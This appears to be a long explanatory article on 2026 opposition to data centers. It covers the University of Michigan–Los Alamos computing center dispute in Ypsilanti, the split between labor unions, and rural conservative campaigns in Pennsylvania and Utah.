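The University of Michigan calls the project a "research computing center" and denies that it is a data center, because it would serve researchers instead of commercial customers. It would still be a data center by the usual definition. The university also says the center would use less than a tenth of the energy of commercial data centers. That is about right for the largest ones, such as the gigawatt campus planned in nearby Saline Township. But the campus that Natelli proposed and then withdrew in North Carolina would have used only two and a half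 times as much energy as the university's center.

#### Nuclear weapons

The university describes the laboratory's weapons-related work as "nuclear stewardship," or using computer models to check that aging warheads remain safe and reliable without test explosions. The simulations can cover a detonation or a more routine process such as the decay of nuclear fuel, and the results help maintain a stockpile of about 3,700 weapons, according to News From The States. The university promises that the site will have no nuclear materials, no manufacturing and no role in live military operations. It also stresses civilian research. One AI tool developed there helps surgeons find leftover brain tumor tissue, and has cut the rate of residual cancer from one in four to one in 25.

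Opponents reply that a data center contributes to weapons through calculation, so a promise not to manufacture weapons does not address their objection. Los Alamos has largely confirmed their account. When the Michigan Daily asked in January 2026 whether the laboratory would use its share for nuclear weapons research, deputy director Patrick Fitch answered, "The short answer is yes" (NukeWatch, *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons*, 2026). A spokesperson later confirmed that the research would also support the development of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons (Salem, *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research*, 2026).

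The civilian work may also contribute to nuclear weapons. The university's own science and technology policy program concluded in STPP (2026) that the partnership ties Michigan to the weapons program even when researchers study other problems, because security agencies fund such work in the hope of using it later. Fitch similarly said that what the laboratory learns from non-weapons research "spins into nuclear weapons." The university and the campaign still disagree about whether this work is acceptable. The university describes it as maintaining existing weapons, while the campaign sees it as preparation for nuclear war. Some residents also fear that the building could become a military target.

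#### Bills, water and the park

The university says it will protect other electricity customers by paying for the substation. That would cover the connection, but the utility, DTE, would still have to generate or buy the power. The effect on household bills will depend on what the university pays for that power.

The center could use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day at full size, according to *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026). That is about as much as 2,200 households use, and slightly less than opponents expect from the project in Imperial County, California. The water would come from the Detroit River through the local utility, not from the Huron River beside the site, and the university is studying whether treated wastewater could cool the center.

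Campaigners wrote in CounterPunch that the project would destroy a waterfront park where local children learned to ride bicycles, but their earlier article in People's Tribune places Hydro Park directly across the river from the site. A more plausible fear is that construction, noise and buildings would spoil the park's surroundings. The university plans to keep about 80 percent of the 124 acres green, including the riverfront, and estimates the center's noise at 40 to 50 decibels. It also notes that township officials previously approved an Amazon distribution center there, which would have brought more traffic.

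Residents' objections include noise, generator emissions and risks to the river, according to *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project* (Allnutt, 2026). The university says backup generators would cover only a tenth of the load and burn a fuel made from vegetable oil.

#### Who would pay

The university's published budget includes $300 million from Los Alamos, $100 million from the state and $220 million from the university itself, which would also arrange $630 million in financing. But in October 2026, university president Domenico Grasso told Representative Debbie Dingell that Los Alamos had not committed any funds. The project's leader, Steven Ceccio, said in November that the laboratory would not invest capital upfront but would help with the cost.

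A Los Alamos spokesperson told Giella that the classified part of the center was not in the planned future budgets of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory's weapons work. These statements are hard to reconcile with a $300 million contribution. If Los Alamos never moved in, the university would still have the debt, and most of the center would need another user.

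### What the township can do

Opponents elsewhere have stopped many projects through zoning, but Michigan's constitution gives the university a degree of independence that exempts it from township zoning. The university also pays no property tax. The township board has therefore had to find other means. According to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*, the board unanimously passed a resolution opposing any Los Alamos nuclear research facility in the township, but such a resolution cannot bind the university.

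Local officials have more power when they control utilities. On April 22, 2026, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority imposed a 12-month moratorium on water and sewer service for data centers. In August, the township paused major electrical projects for six months, according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*. The university does not expect to start construction until late 2027, after both moratoriums expire, unless officials extend them.

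Officials and campaigners have not always agreed. Ypsilanti Township's *Information on Proposed Data Center* included an appeal to residents to support moving the project to another property, part of the historic Willow Run industrial complex, but Stop the Data Center does not want it built anywhere. The university eventually rejected Willow Run because of contamination, property complications and a lack of local government support.

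In September, residents at a town hall demanded or begged that the university drop the plan, according to Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (2026). On November 19, about 200 people rallied outside the regents' meeting, where the board voted 7-1 to approve up to $785 million in construction costs. Regent Paul Brown, who cast the only vote against, had said in August that the way the university was forcing the project on residents "looks like environmental racism." West Willow, which the campaign describes as the neighborhood nearest the dispute, is mostly Black and brown.

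Samilton (2026) reported in *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* that the township said after the vote it would sue. Officials repeated the threat at a meeting that evening and rejected the university's offer of community benefits, according to Allnutt (2026) in *‘We don't want your community benefits’*. The university has promised the greater Ypsilanti area $5 million over five years.

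In early December the university was still moving ahead with the data center, according to *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a “Trojan Horse” for Nuclear Research* (Harb, 2026). It put the cost of the first phase at $450 million. Environmental studies will continue until March 2027, and the center could open in 2030 or 2031.

### How the campaign works

Stop the Data Center began with posters, stickers and door-to-door visits, and 83 people came to its first assembly. It now claims hundreds of active members, including some of the university's graduate workers. It organizes through a spokescouncil, as activists did in the anti-globalization protests around 2000 and in Occupy Wall Street.

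The members divide into working groups, each with a task such as cooking, lobbying, making art or sending postcards to officials. Samantha Stewart told Truthout that she knew of 17 that met regularly, while the campaign's own account gives a range of 15 to 25. Once a month, every group sends one delegate, or "spoke," to a small meeting, where the delegates exchange news and ask one another for help. The cooks, for example, might offer to feed people at an event and ask for more volunteers.

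The delegates to the Ypsilanti spokescouncil only coordinate, unlike those in many spokescouncils, who make decisions for the whole organization. No central body can tell a working group what to do.

A larger assembly, also monthly, usually attracts 50 to 100 people. It opens by giving newcomers a short history of the campaign. Each working group then describes its plans, and people join whichever interests them. The organizers always provide food and child care, so parents and people coming straight from work can take part.

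All members agree not to publicly condemn one another and not to help the police prosecute one another. These agreements allow people who write postcards to work beside people whose methods they might never use themselves. Members do not have to agree about AI, nuclear weapons or capitalism.

The campaign's most contentious tactic is the home demonstration. During one summer, between 80 and 150 people spoke against the project at township board meetings, but the board would not put it on the agenda. About 40 protesters in silly ties then visited the homes of several board members who supported the project, chanting for no more than ten minutes at each. At its next meeting, the board took up the issue and passed resolutions against the data center. The campaign credits the visits for this change, and the timing supports that claim, although months of crowded meetings had already put pressure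 on the board.

Protesters have also visited the homes of dozens of university and Los Alamos officials. Six activists arrested at a Los Alamos event on the Ann Arbor campus faced felony charges for trespassing and taking food. According to CounterPunch, the county prosecutor later dropped the charges, citing the First Amendment.

The campaign also takes credit for delaying the project twice, by a year each time. The university's timeline supports part of this, since the university spent much of late 2025 and the first half of 2026 studying Willow Run, partly at the township's request. Local pressure delayed the university, but some of it came from officials who wanted to move the data center rather than stop it.

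### Contact with Trump voters

The campaign wrote in CounterPunch that canvassers found opponents of the project in homes "from Trump 2028 flag-wavers to queer commune dwellers." It claimed that every neighbor they canvassed agreed. That is unlikely, and people who talk to canvassers may be friendlier to the cause than those who don't answer the door. Stewart's memory of houses with Trump signs does support the narrower point that some Trump voters there strongly oppose the data center.

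Republicans do not seem to have joined Stewart's campaign in large numbers. Stewart said they mostly lack organizing experience, and described her own group as multiracial and "very trans." The two sides "don't gel super well," she told Truthout, but the Republicans "do their own stuff and we do coordinate." She did not give an example of that coordination or name a Republican group. The campaign may also keep some conservatives away by calling the Trump administration a "fascist regime" in its writing.

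Nathan Kim described attending an organizing meetup in a more conservative setting. It was held in Augusta, another Michigan community facing a data center proposal, in a barn fitted out for watching University of Michigan football, with a sign reading "Faith, Family, Freedom" over the door. Kim said he met Trump supporters fairly often in his organizing, but he did not say how many were at the meetup or whether it led to joint action.

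Contact between left and right has been warmer elsewhere in Michigan. Wheeler and Dunlap's *Data center opposition represents “fight to unite the working class”* reports that the musician and activist Seth Bernard hugged conservatives he had argued with on Facebook at a crowded township meeting in Kalkaska County, in the north of the state, where they were opposing a data center on state land. ZNetwork's *The Fight Against Data Centers* describes the national resistance as largely spontaneous and without a central organization.

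The left-wing campaign in Ypsilanti and Republican opponents want to stop the same project. They do not share an organization, but Stewart says they coordinate. No Republican has publicly described the arrangement. In Augusta, there is evidence that people met across political lines, but not that they formed a lasting alliance. A Trump voter could help with one task through the working groups without joining anything larger, so the campaign could become more politically mixed without a formal agreement between left and right.

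## Unions on both sides

Nathan Kim joined the opposition in Ypsilanti through his union, the Graduate Employees' Organization (GEO). It represents more than 3,300 graduate instructors and assistants at the University of Michigan, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *University of Michigan graduate student workers’ union extends contract* (2026). The building trades, which are the unions of electricians, pipefitters, laborers and other construction workers, mostly support data centers. Their federation, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), has more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

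### The graduate workers' case

Truthout reported that GEO's slogan is "AI is not inevitable." A wider group of campus workers had used the phrase in November 2024 as the title of a half-day workshop for more than 50 faculty, staff, librarians and graduate students. *Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action* (2025), by some of the organizers, reports that satirical flyers saying the internet was not inevitable appeared overnight beside theirs.

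Kim and another GEO organizer, Shreya Chowdhary, set out their case with the professor Justine Zhang in *AI as a War Issue, War as a Workers’ Issue*, an article for the American Association of University Professors. When GEO went on strike for four months in 2023, the university pushed faculty to cover for the strikers with what the three call "sham grades." The university has also worked on a grading tool called GraderGPT. Graduate instructors have leverage in a strike because nobody else wants to grade hundreds of papers, so software that could grade them would weaken that leverage even if no one lost a job. The article does not identify any teaching job that the university has replaced with AI.

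They also object that the university has cut positions and arts funding while putting $850 million into the Los Alamos project. Most of that sum is financing that the university could not simply have spent on salaries, but the repayments could compete with teaching for funds if Los Alamos does not cover them.

The third argument is about military research. The organizers ask colleagues whether they could refuse if an adviser asked them to work on the Los Alamos project, which turns an objection to nuclear weapons into a question about power at work. They say this has persuaded graduate workers to sign union cards in engineering departments where the union had been weak.

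Stopping the data center would directly address only the objection to military research. The university's version of ChatGPT has run since 2023 without the new building, and a union contract may be a better way to restrict a grading tool. Workers at the University of Michigan have already won contract protections on AI, according to Academe Blog's *Meeting the Moment* (2026).

The campus campaign drew more than 200 people to a meeting in October 2025 and over 800 signatures to a petition that December. Accounts differ on how closely it works with residents. Truthout described campus workers and neighbors as in coalition, and the AAUP article mentions joint meetings. But Kim said in September 2026 that the union's efforts were not connected to the township, its residents or Stop the Data Center (Epperson, 2026, *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*).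 The two campaigns probably share some members and information, but they are separate organizations.

### Where other unions stand

In April 2026 about half a dozen union leaders stood beside Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont as he called for a national moratorium on data center construction. Only the leaders from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown, Bloomberg Law reported. By the end of the summer the main unions had taken these positions:

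| Organization | Position on a moratorium |
|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Formally supports Sanders's bill |
| American Association of University Professors | Supports a moratorium |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Its president wants a slowdown, but the union had not formally endorsed the bill by June |
| AFSCME (state, county and municipal employees) | Asks its affiliates to consider supporting state and local moratoriums |
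| American Federation of Teachers | Does not support one, and wants safeguards instead |
| AFL-CIO | Its president rejects one, and the federation wants conditions on growth |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | Opposes bans and wants labor standards |
| United Association (UA, plumbers and pipefitters) | Opposes a national moratorium |

The nurses object mainly to what AI does in hospitals. Jamie Brown, a co-president of their union, said executives were using AI to justify unsafe staffing levels and to replace nurses' clinical judgment. Public employees object because tax breaks for data centers reduce the budgets that pay them. In August, delegates at AFSCME's convention approved *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution that opposes most nondisclosure agreements and all state and local subsidies for data centers. Some local unions of teachers, hotel staff and home care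 workers have gone further and joined coalitions against data centers, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026).

The organizers of GEO, a local of the American Federation of Teachers, are more radical than their national union. The federation's president, Randi Weingarten, stood with Sanders in April but said in May that she was deferring to the AFL-CIO.

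The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, has nearly 15 million workers in about 65 unions and answers to both nurses and electricians. Its June 2026 convention adopted *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, a resolution that treats data centers and AI as separate problems. The federation wants union members to build, run and maintain data centers, and operators to pay their fair share of taxes, energy costs and water costs. It also wants any subsidy to come with labor standards and a clawback, which lets a government recover its money if the company breaks its promises. On AI, the federation resolves to stop "Big Tech billionaires" from recklessly releasing dangerous technology. The resolution does not call for a moratorium. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, agreed that AI needs guardrails but said a moratorium was not "the way to get there," The Real News reported.

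Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said the resolution fell short. She and Shuler both want rules on AI at work, but Nelson wants to slow construction until the rules exist. The AFL-CIO would let construction continue while it seeks the same protections through legislation and union contracts. Its approach keeps construction workers employed but gives up the threat of a slowdown, which might make technology companies negotiate.

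### The building trades' case

Many construction workers have no income from their trade between projects except unemployment benefits, so a long run of large projects is worth a great deal to them. Data centers account for at least 40 percent of the hours worked by building trades members in central Ohio and at least half of those worked by IBEW Local 26 around Washington, D.C., according to *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026). Data centers also create work at power plants. A Boilermakers local in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years as plants closed, but is now assembling a class of more than 200.

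The work also tends to pay well. Fraser Patterson, who runs a hiring platform for construction workers, told Fortune (2025) that contractors could afford higher wages because data center budgets were looser than usual.

Technology companies also pay for training. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed program for electricians, and NABTU has reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and the investment firm BlackRock. In April 2026, NABTU (2026) announced the first project labor agreement under its deal with OpenAI, covering the Stargate campus in Michigan. A project labor agreement sets pay and working conditions for a site before construction begins. Tucson's socialists thought they had stopped Project Blue, a data center in Arizona, but unions have negotiated a project labor agreement for it too.

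In return, the companies get allies whom local officials know. Union members come to packed council meetings and respond to complaints about water, noise and bills, which executives rarely do. Rob Bair, who heads Pennsylvania's building trades council, advises towns to ask the companies for project changes or money for schools instead of simply refusing. Some residents resent the unions' tactics. In Joliet, Illinois, union members sat in the front row with signs reading "vote yes for union jobs," and resident Alicia Morales told the council that they had bullied people on the way in.

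The unions are probably more influential in state legislatures. They worked against a moratorium in Maine, new standards in Illinois and the repeal of a sales tax exemption in Virginia. In Colorado, the Democratic state senator Cathy Kipp added tax incentives to her data center bill to win labor's support, but withdrew the bill when the unions still opposed it. "This was never going to get through without labor support," she said (Plautz, 2026, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*).

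These campaigns weaken one of the unions' arguments. Mark McManus, president of the UA, says companies would build data centers even if his members refused the work. He is probably right, since union members make up only about a third of the commercial construction workforce. But opponents are also asking the unions to stop lobbying against restrictions, and Kipp's experience suggests that ending that lobbying could change what states allow.

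Don Slaiman of IBEW Local 26 argues that if unions say no to data centers, the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker. This is a good argument against a moratorium in one state or county, but not against a national one, which would leave developers no other state to build in.

The construction unions reject a national moratorium too. The IBEW asked members in a May 2026 memo to lobby Congress against bans. In July, after Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey called for a nationwide pause, UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) urged members to fight back at every level of government. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by late October, unions including the electricians and plumbers had partnered with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to oppose moratoriums. The group describes its aim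 more mildly, as working with governments on standards and guardrails, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026).

Building trades leaders accept some regulation, especially when it protects their members. NABTU supports the federal Power for the People Act, which combines labor standards with incentives for data centers to supply their own electricity. But in Illinois, unions fought proposed standards that would have required data centers to supply their own electricity.

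### How many jobs, and for how long

Both sides can cite accurate job figures because they count different jobs. A data center takes thousands of people to build over a few years, but far fewer to run over the following decades. *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026) reports that Oracle expects Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex in New Mexico, to create more than 7,000 construction jobs and 1,500 long-term ones. These are a company's promises for an exceptionally large project. An older data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, employs about 60 people.

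Goldman Sachs estimated in December 2026 that data centers had added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, up from 212,000 in its June estimate. The bank compared employment in the kinds of construction most exposed to data centers with the trend for construction as a whole, and counted the difference as jobs added by data centers. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the result is not a headcount. Some of the extra workers may have been building power plants or factories, which need many of the same trades. The data center jobs also end when each building is finished.

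Even so, the number supports the unions' claim that the boom is large. The country lost 6,000 jobs in November, while contractors who do specialized work on commercial buildings added 8,800.

Plautz put data centers at nearly 30 percent of the value of all construction, but Bloomberg Law reported 2.3 percent of construction spending, or $50 billion. The lower figure is consistent with total American construction spending of about $2.2 trillion a year. The higher one probably refers to a narrower category, such as certain commercial buildings.

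Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, objects when legislators dismiss construction jobs as temporary, because construction "is about a string of temporary jobs." Data centers can also provide repeat work. About a quarter of Local 26's data center work is upgrading existing electrical systems, according to Construction Owners. The work will last only as long as companies keep building or upgrading data centers, so construction workers would be among the first to suffer if the boom ended.

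#### What a permanent job costs the public

Permanent jobs matter most when a government offers a long tax break. Stream's first proposal at STAMP included $3.9 million in tax exemptions for each of its 122 permanent jobs. At the promised salaries, the exemptions equaled 32 to 48 years of the permanent payroll.

The cost is about $2.1 million per job after subtracting the local revenue that the county agency expected. Stream is asking for $1.43 billion for its second proposal, which would need to create about 370 permanent jobs to match the first proposal's $3.9 million per job.

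The building trades could fairly object that this calculation leaves out their members' work. Suppose, for illustration, that construction employed 1,000 people for three years and the 122 permanent jobs lasted 20 years. The first proposal would then have provided 5,440 years of work, at about $87,000 in exemptions for each year, compared with about $193,000 if only the permanent jobs were counted. Even the lower figure is roughly what one of the permanent workers would earn in a year.

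#### Jobs lost to AI

Job loss is the most speculative part of the opponents' case. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count omits people who were never hired because of AI, so it probably understates the effect. But the announced cuts have not risen steadily. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

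The 319,000 and 208,000 estimates measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. Workers who lose jobs to AI also rarely get the new ones. Goldman Sachs found the weakest employment in fields such as marketing, graphic design and customer service, and one of its analysts said that displaced office workers may be poorly suited to the electrical and construction work in demand. A graduate instructor and an electrician can therefore disagree about the boom and both be right about what it means for their own jobs.

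### Union members on opposite sides

In Nevada, some unions want more data centers and others want a moratorium. *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that the disagreement had not caused a major split in the state's labor movement by October 2026. Pennsylvania's unions are also divided. Bair stood beside the governor and Amazon executives when they announced $20 billion in data center projects, while delegates from two Pennsylvania locals helped write the AFSCME resolution that opposed subsidies and suggested moratoriums.

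In Murdock, Nebraska, a village of about 275 people, an alliance of conservative farmers and the Sierra Club argued against labor leaders at a crowded firehouse meeting. Mike Gage, president of the Nebraska AFL-CIO, told Weissert and Montoya Bryan that he worried about AI replacing some workers but still saw data center projects as an opportunity for small towns. Cass County, which includes Murdock, has since paused data center development for 12 months.

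Some of the sharpest disagreement is inside the construction unions. Labor Notes, a magazine that often supports rank-and-file members against union leaders, interviewed members of nine locals that build data centers. Many feared higher electricity bills at home, and some worried that their neighbors would come to hate the union. Sandra Boyd, an IBEW apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, said her sites had almost no fully qualified electricians to train apprentices. In California, IBEW steward Andres Gutierrez described 58-hour weeks on an Amazon site so crowded that workers yelled at one another to move ladders.

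Nine locals are too few to represent 3 million members, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk to Labor Notes. But union officers may be hiding some of the discontent. They do not want members to criticize the projects in public, so Boyd and Gutierrez are both pseudonyms.

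## Trump supporters and conservative populists

Many rural counties have conservative opponents like the farmers who argued with union leaders in Murdock, Nebraska. These local opponents usually object to one project on one piece of land. A rancher who wants to protect a spring, for example, may have no opinion on AI or the technology industry's power. National figures such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson are conservative populists, people on the right who see large technology companies as an elite acting against ordinary Americans. They object to the industry's power, and some of their allies fear AI itself.

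### What rural conservatives want to protect

Many opponents' first concern is farmland and the look of the area. Sam Burleigh, a co-founder of Concerned Citizens of Montour County, told Spotlight PA (2025) that building industry on so much land would damage "the whole rural atmosphere." He objected to any industry on that scale, not only data centers.

Neighbors also worry about property values, which a data center can lower or raise. Noise and traffic can make a house harder to sell, while a developer may pay far more for farmland than another farmer would. In Utah, activists were furious to learn that the speaker of the state House had recently bought thousands of acres near a planned data center, because they expected the project to make his land more valuable.

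The argument about local control is more distinctively conservative. Many Republicans believe that the government closest to a community should decide what gets built there, and this belief has put them in conflict with leaders of their own party over data centers. Trump has directed his administration to bypass environmental and permitting rules that give local communities a say, and Republican state officials have courted developers.

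Conservatives also object to subsidies for rich companies. Blaze Media's *How data centers could spark the next populist revolt* argues that utilities spread the cost of new substations and power lines across all their customers, which "socializes the costs of Big Tech's growth while privatizing the gains." The article recommends neighborhood batteries, while Tucson's socialists want a publicly owned utility.

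Some of the distrust is political. Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and all three had restored them by the spring of 2023. Another Blaze Media article describes a few technology owners, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, as a common enemy of the populist right and "the woke Left." The suspensions may make conservatives more willing to believe the worst about technology companies, but they seem to matter little in local disputes. In the fullest reports from Montour County, Pennsylvania, and Box Elder County, Utah, residents complain about land, bills, taxes and water, and nobody mentions the suspensions.

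### Montour County, Pennsylvania

Talen Energy owns a 1,528-megawatt gas-fired power plant in Montour County, which has about 18,000 people. In 2025 Talen asked the county to rezone nearby farmland as industrial, the first step toward a data center of 12 to 15 buildings. The company said the project would take 350 acres used for soybeans, corn and livestock. The whole request covered about 1,300 acres in some accounts and just over 800 in others. A Talen spokesperson said the change would match the zoning of the company's other land in the area.

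More than 300 residents, about one in 60 people in the county, attended the county planning commission's meeting on November 19, 2025. Most were loyal Trump supporters, according to a Reuters report that The Standard republished as *Trump's push for more AI data centers faces backlash*. Reuters did not explain how it knew this. Trump carried the county by 20 percentage points in 2024, so roughly four in ten voters chose someone else. Two women at the meeting sang "This Land Is Your Land," by the left-wing folk singer Woody Guthrie, with new lyrics opposing the rezoning.

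Theresa McCollum, a 70-year-old Trump supporter, blamed "a society that has forgotten about the small person." Craig High, 39, also a Trump supporter, wanted Washington to "stay out" and said both parties were pushing data centers. Residents also feared higher bills. Pennsylvania's electricity prices had risen about 15 percent in a year, roughly double the average national increase. The state is in the PJM region, where the evidence that data centers raise costs is strongest.

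The planning commission voted 6-1 against the rezoning, but its vote was only advisory. On February 10, 2026, the three county commissioners unanimously denied the request, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania County Denies Rezoning Plan That Would Have Allowed a Data Center*. Rebecca Dressler, the Republican who chairs the board, said Talen had not shown that the benefits outweighed "documented and foreseeable public harms." She had earlier told Reuters that residents were not against development and wanted "growth that fits who we are."

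Kearney (2026) reported in *Local regulators deny rezoning request for Pennsylvania data center development* that the site was expected to serve Amazon and that Talen would keep pursuing it. Analysts at the consultancy Capstone thought the two companies would either try harder in Montour or look for a former industrial site elsewhere in Pennsylvania.

The campaign had outside help from Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, an organizer for the environmental group Food & Water Watch, who spent months mobilizing opposition in Montour and similar places. Trump supporters in Montour were on the same side as a group that also campaigned for New York's moratorium and whose wider goals many of them probably reject. Reuters described farmers, environmentalists and homeowners as a growing coalition, but did not report how closely they planned together.

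### Box Elder County, Utah

Celebrity investor Kevin O'Leary's company, O'Leary Digital, proposed the Stratos project in Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote. The 40,000-acre site would have up to 9 gigawatts of power generation. Nine gigawatts is more than double what all of Utah uses, according to New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah*.

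The three county commissioners discussed the plan at a packed meeting on April 27, 2026. Their chair complained that state leaders had brought it to them "in the last hour" and expected them to hurry. On May 4 they moved to a fairground gymnasium to fit a crowd of hundreds, but again refused to take public comment. When people shouted at them, they left the room, continued the meeting online and voted 3-0 in favor.

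The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the vote gave Utah's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) control of land use at the site for 50 years, so county zoning does not apply there. State lawmakers created MIDA in 2007 to help protect an Air Force base from closure. It can tax, borrow and regulate land much as a city can. Its other projects include a ski lodge.

#### Taxes, grass and water

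The next morning, Brenna Williams, a Republican and retired econometrician, asked to file a referendum. She helped found Box Elder Accountability Referendum (BEAR), a nonpartisan group that soon had about 200 members. She first objected to the tax terms. New Lines reported that the developers would pay an energy tax of 0.5 percent instead of 6 percent and get a rebate of the property tax on their equipment. The county had raised property taxes a few years earlier to support schools, which hurt its many retirees. Williams asked why "podunk retired people" should support billionaires.

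Ranchers worried that the project would harm their grass and springs. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, calculated that it would release as much heat into the valley each day as 23 nuclear bombs. The comparison gives the total energy, but not how much warmer the valley would become. Even a modest change could hurt ranchers, because moisture that condenses at night keeps their rangeland alive. Odell Rinderknecht, who runs cattle a few miles away, feared that new wells would dry up his spring.

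Estimates of the project's water use have fallen sharply. In the spring, when officials were urging residents to save water for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, a figure of up to 50,000 acre-feet a year circulated. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.) The environmental law firm Earthjustice now puts the project's consumption at 986.55 acre-feet a year, about a fiftieth of that. This is about 880,000 gallons a day, enough for about 2,900 households and consistent with O'Leary Digital's promise to stay under 900,000.

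O'Leary Digital says it will consume no new water because it would take over a ranch's existing water right. Opponents answer that the ranch uses the water seasonally, while a data center would need it all year. The state engineer therefore has to compare how much water the ranch consumes now with how much the project would consume. By the December 1 deadline, opponents had filed more than 900 formal protests at $15 each, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). Some pasted in standard text from activism apps, while others, including a canal company with senior water rights and Utah's wildlife agency, wrote detailed objections.

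#### The outcome so far

Voters punished the officials responsible in the June Republican primary. Commissioners Boyd Bingham and Lee Perry lost their seats, as did Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate and chair of MIDA. No sitting Senate president or House speaker in modern Utah had lost a primary before, according to KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers*. Adams had other problems, including anger over a law inspired by a relative's criminal case. Asked whether he thought the data center vote had cost him the election, Perry answered, "Yes I do," according to FOX 13's *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties*.

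The two challengers led by modest margins, with nearly 52 and nearly 54 percent in early returns, News From The States reported, and turnout was about 33 percent. The advocacy group Stewardship Utah had released a poll in which seven in ten county voters opposed Stratos. Many Republicans evidently disliked the project but either did not make it their deciding issue or did not vote.

Opponents have had less success against the project itself. The county attorney rejected BEAR's referendum applications in May, and BEAR sued. The case depends partly on whether the commissioners' decisions were "administrative" (Banta, 2026, *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*), because Utah allows referendums on laws but not on administrative acts. The decisions did not go to voters in November.

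O'Leary agreed in June to cut the site by about half and admitted he had "screwed up" the project's introduction. His company says the first phase of power generation will be limited to 1.5 gigawatts. That is 15 times the maximum planned for the Los Alamos project in Ypsilanti, and the long-term total could still reach 9 gigawatts, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*.

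On December 2 the Box Elder County commissioners banned data centers from the county's unincorporated land if they need at least 10 megawatts of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that Stratos is exempt. Stratos still needs a water right, which could take up to 18 months to get, and other permits. Three lawsuits were pending in the fall.

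#### Ranchers and environmentalists

Ben Abbott, an environmental scientist at Brigham Young University, said Box Elder ranchers and Salt Lake City environmentalists were "working hand in hand." Williams and Abbott answered questions together at a local meeting of about 150 people. In May, BEAR members joined a rally at the state Capitol that also drew progressive politicians. James Stambridge, a longtime member of a far-right militia, also attended and said he had "stepped away from my brothers" to oppose the data center.

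Cooperation had limits even among locals who wanted answers about the project. Tim Douglas, whose family has farmed nearby since 1914, was angry that protesters from Salt Lake City had shouted down the commissioners. When he heard that people at the Capitol had chanted "Our land, our water," he said that neither the land nor the water was theirs.

### National critics

Carlson, a former Fox News host, argues against data centers by criticizing their promoters' arrogance. He said on a podcast that the promoters describe the harms, offer hardly any benefits and then call the whole thing inevitable. Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast, attacks the alliance between the White House and the industry. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* reports that he called it "crony capitalism" and said the technology executives "actually unite the populist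 left and right."

Jobs are central to the populist argument against AI. In January 2026, the conservative journalist Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell described four factions competing for Trump's attention on AI (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). One wanted to speed up development, and the other three opposed it. The populists among those three wanted to rebuild manufacturing and feared that AI would replace workers.

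Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement, chairs Humans First, which organized protests against data centers in July with the support of Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman from Georgia. Kremer said the technology "could wipe us off the face of the planet," according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*. Talen could resolve Dressler's concern about the character of Montour County by building elsewhere, but that would not reduce the danger Kremer describes.

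Local opponents do not need national figures to organize, though these figures bring attention that a county group could not get for itself. Near Tulsa, Oklahoma, Kyle Schmidt, who voted for Trump three times, organized his neighbors against a Google data center. They raised money for a lawsuit by knocking on doors and holding a barbecue in a parking lot. Their only large donor was the Oklahoma Farm Bureau, which gave $15,000, according to Halper's *Amid Data Center Protests*.

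### The conservative case for building

Many conservatives support data centers, and they also appeal to prosperity, patriotism and property. Trump promises towns that accept them "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place." Build American AI, an advocacy group with $50 million to spend, planned to make a similar case in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Republican lawmakers in Utah expected Stratos to create about 2,000 jobs, but its tax breaks make the promise of lower taxes less convincing.

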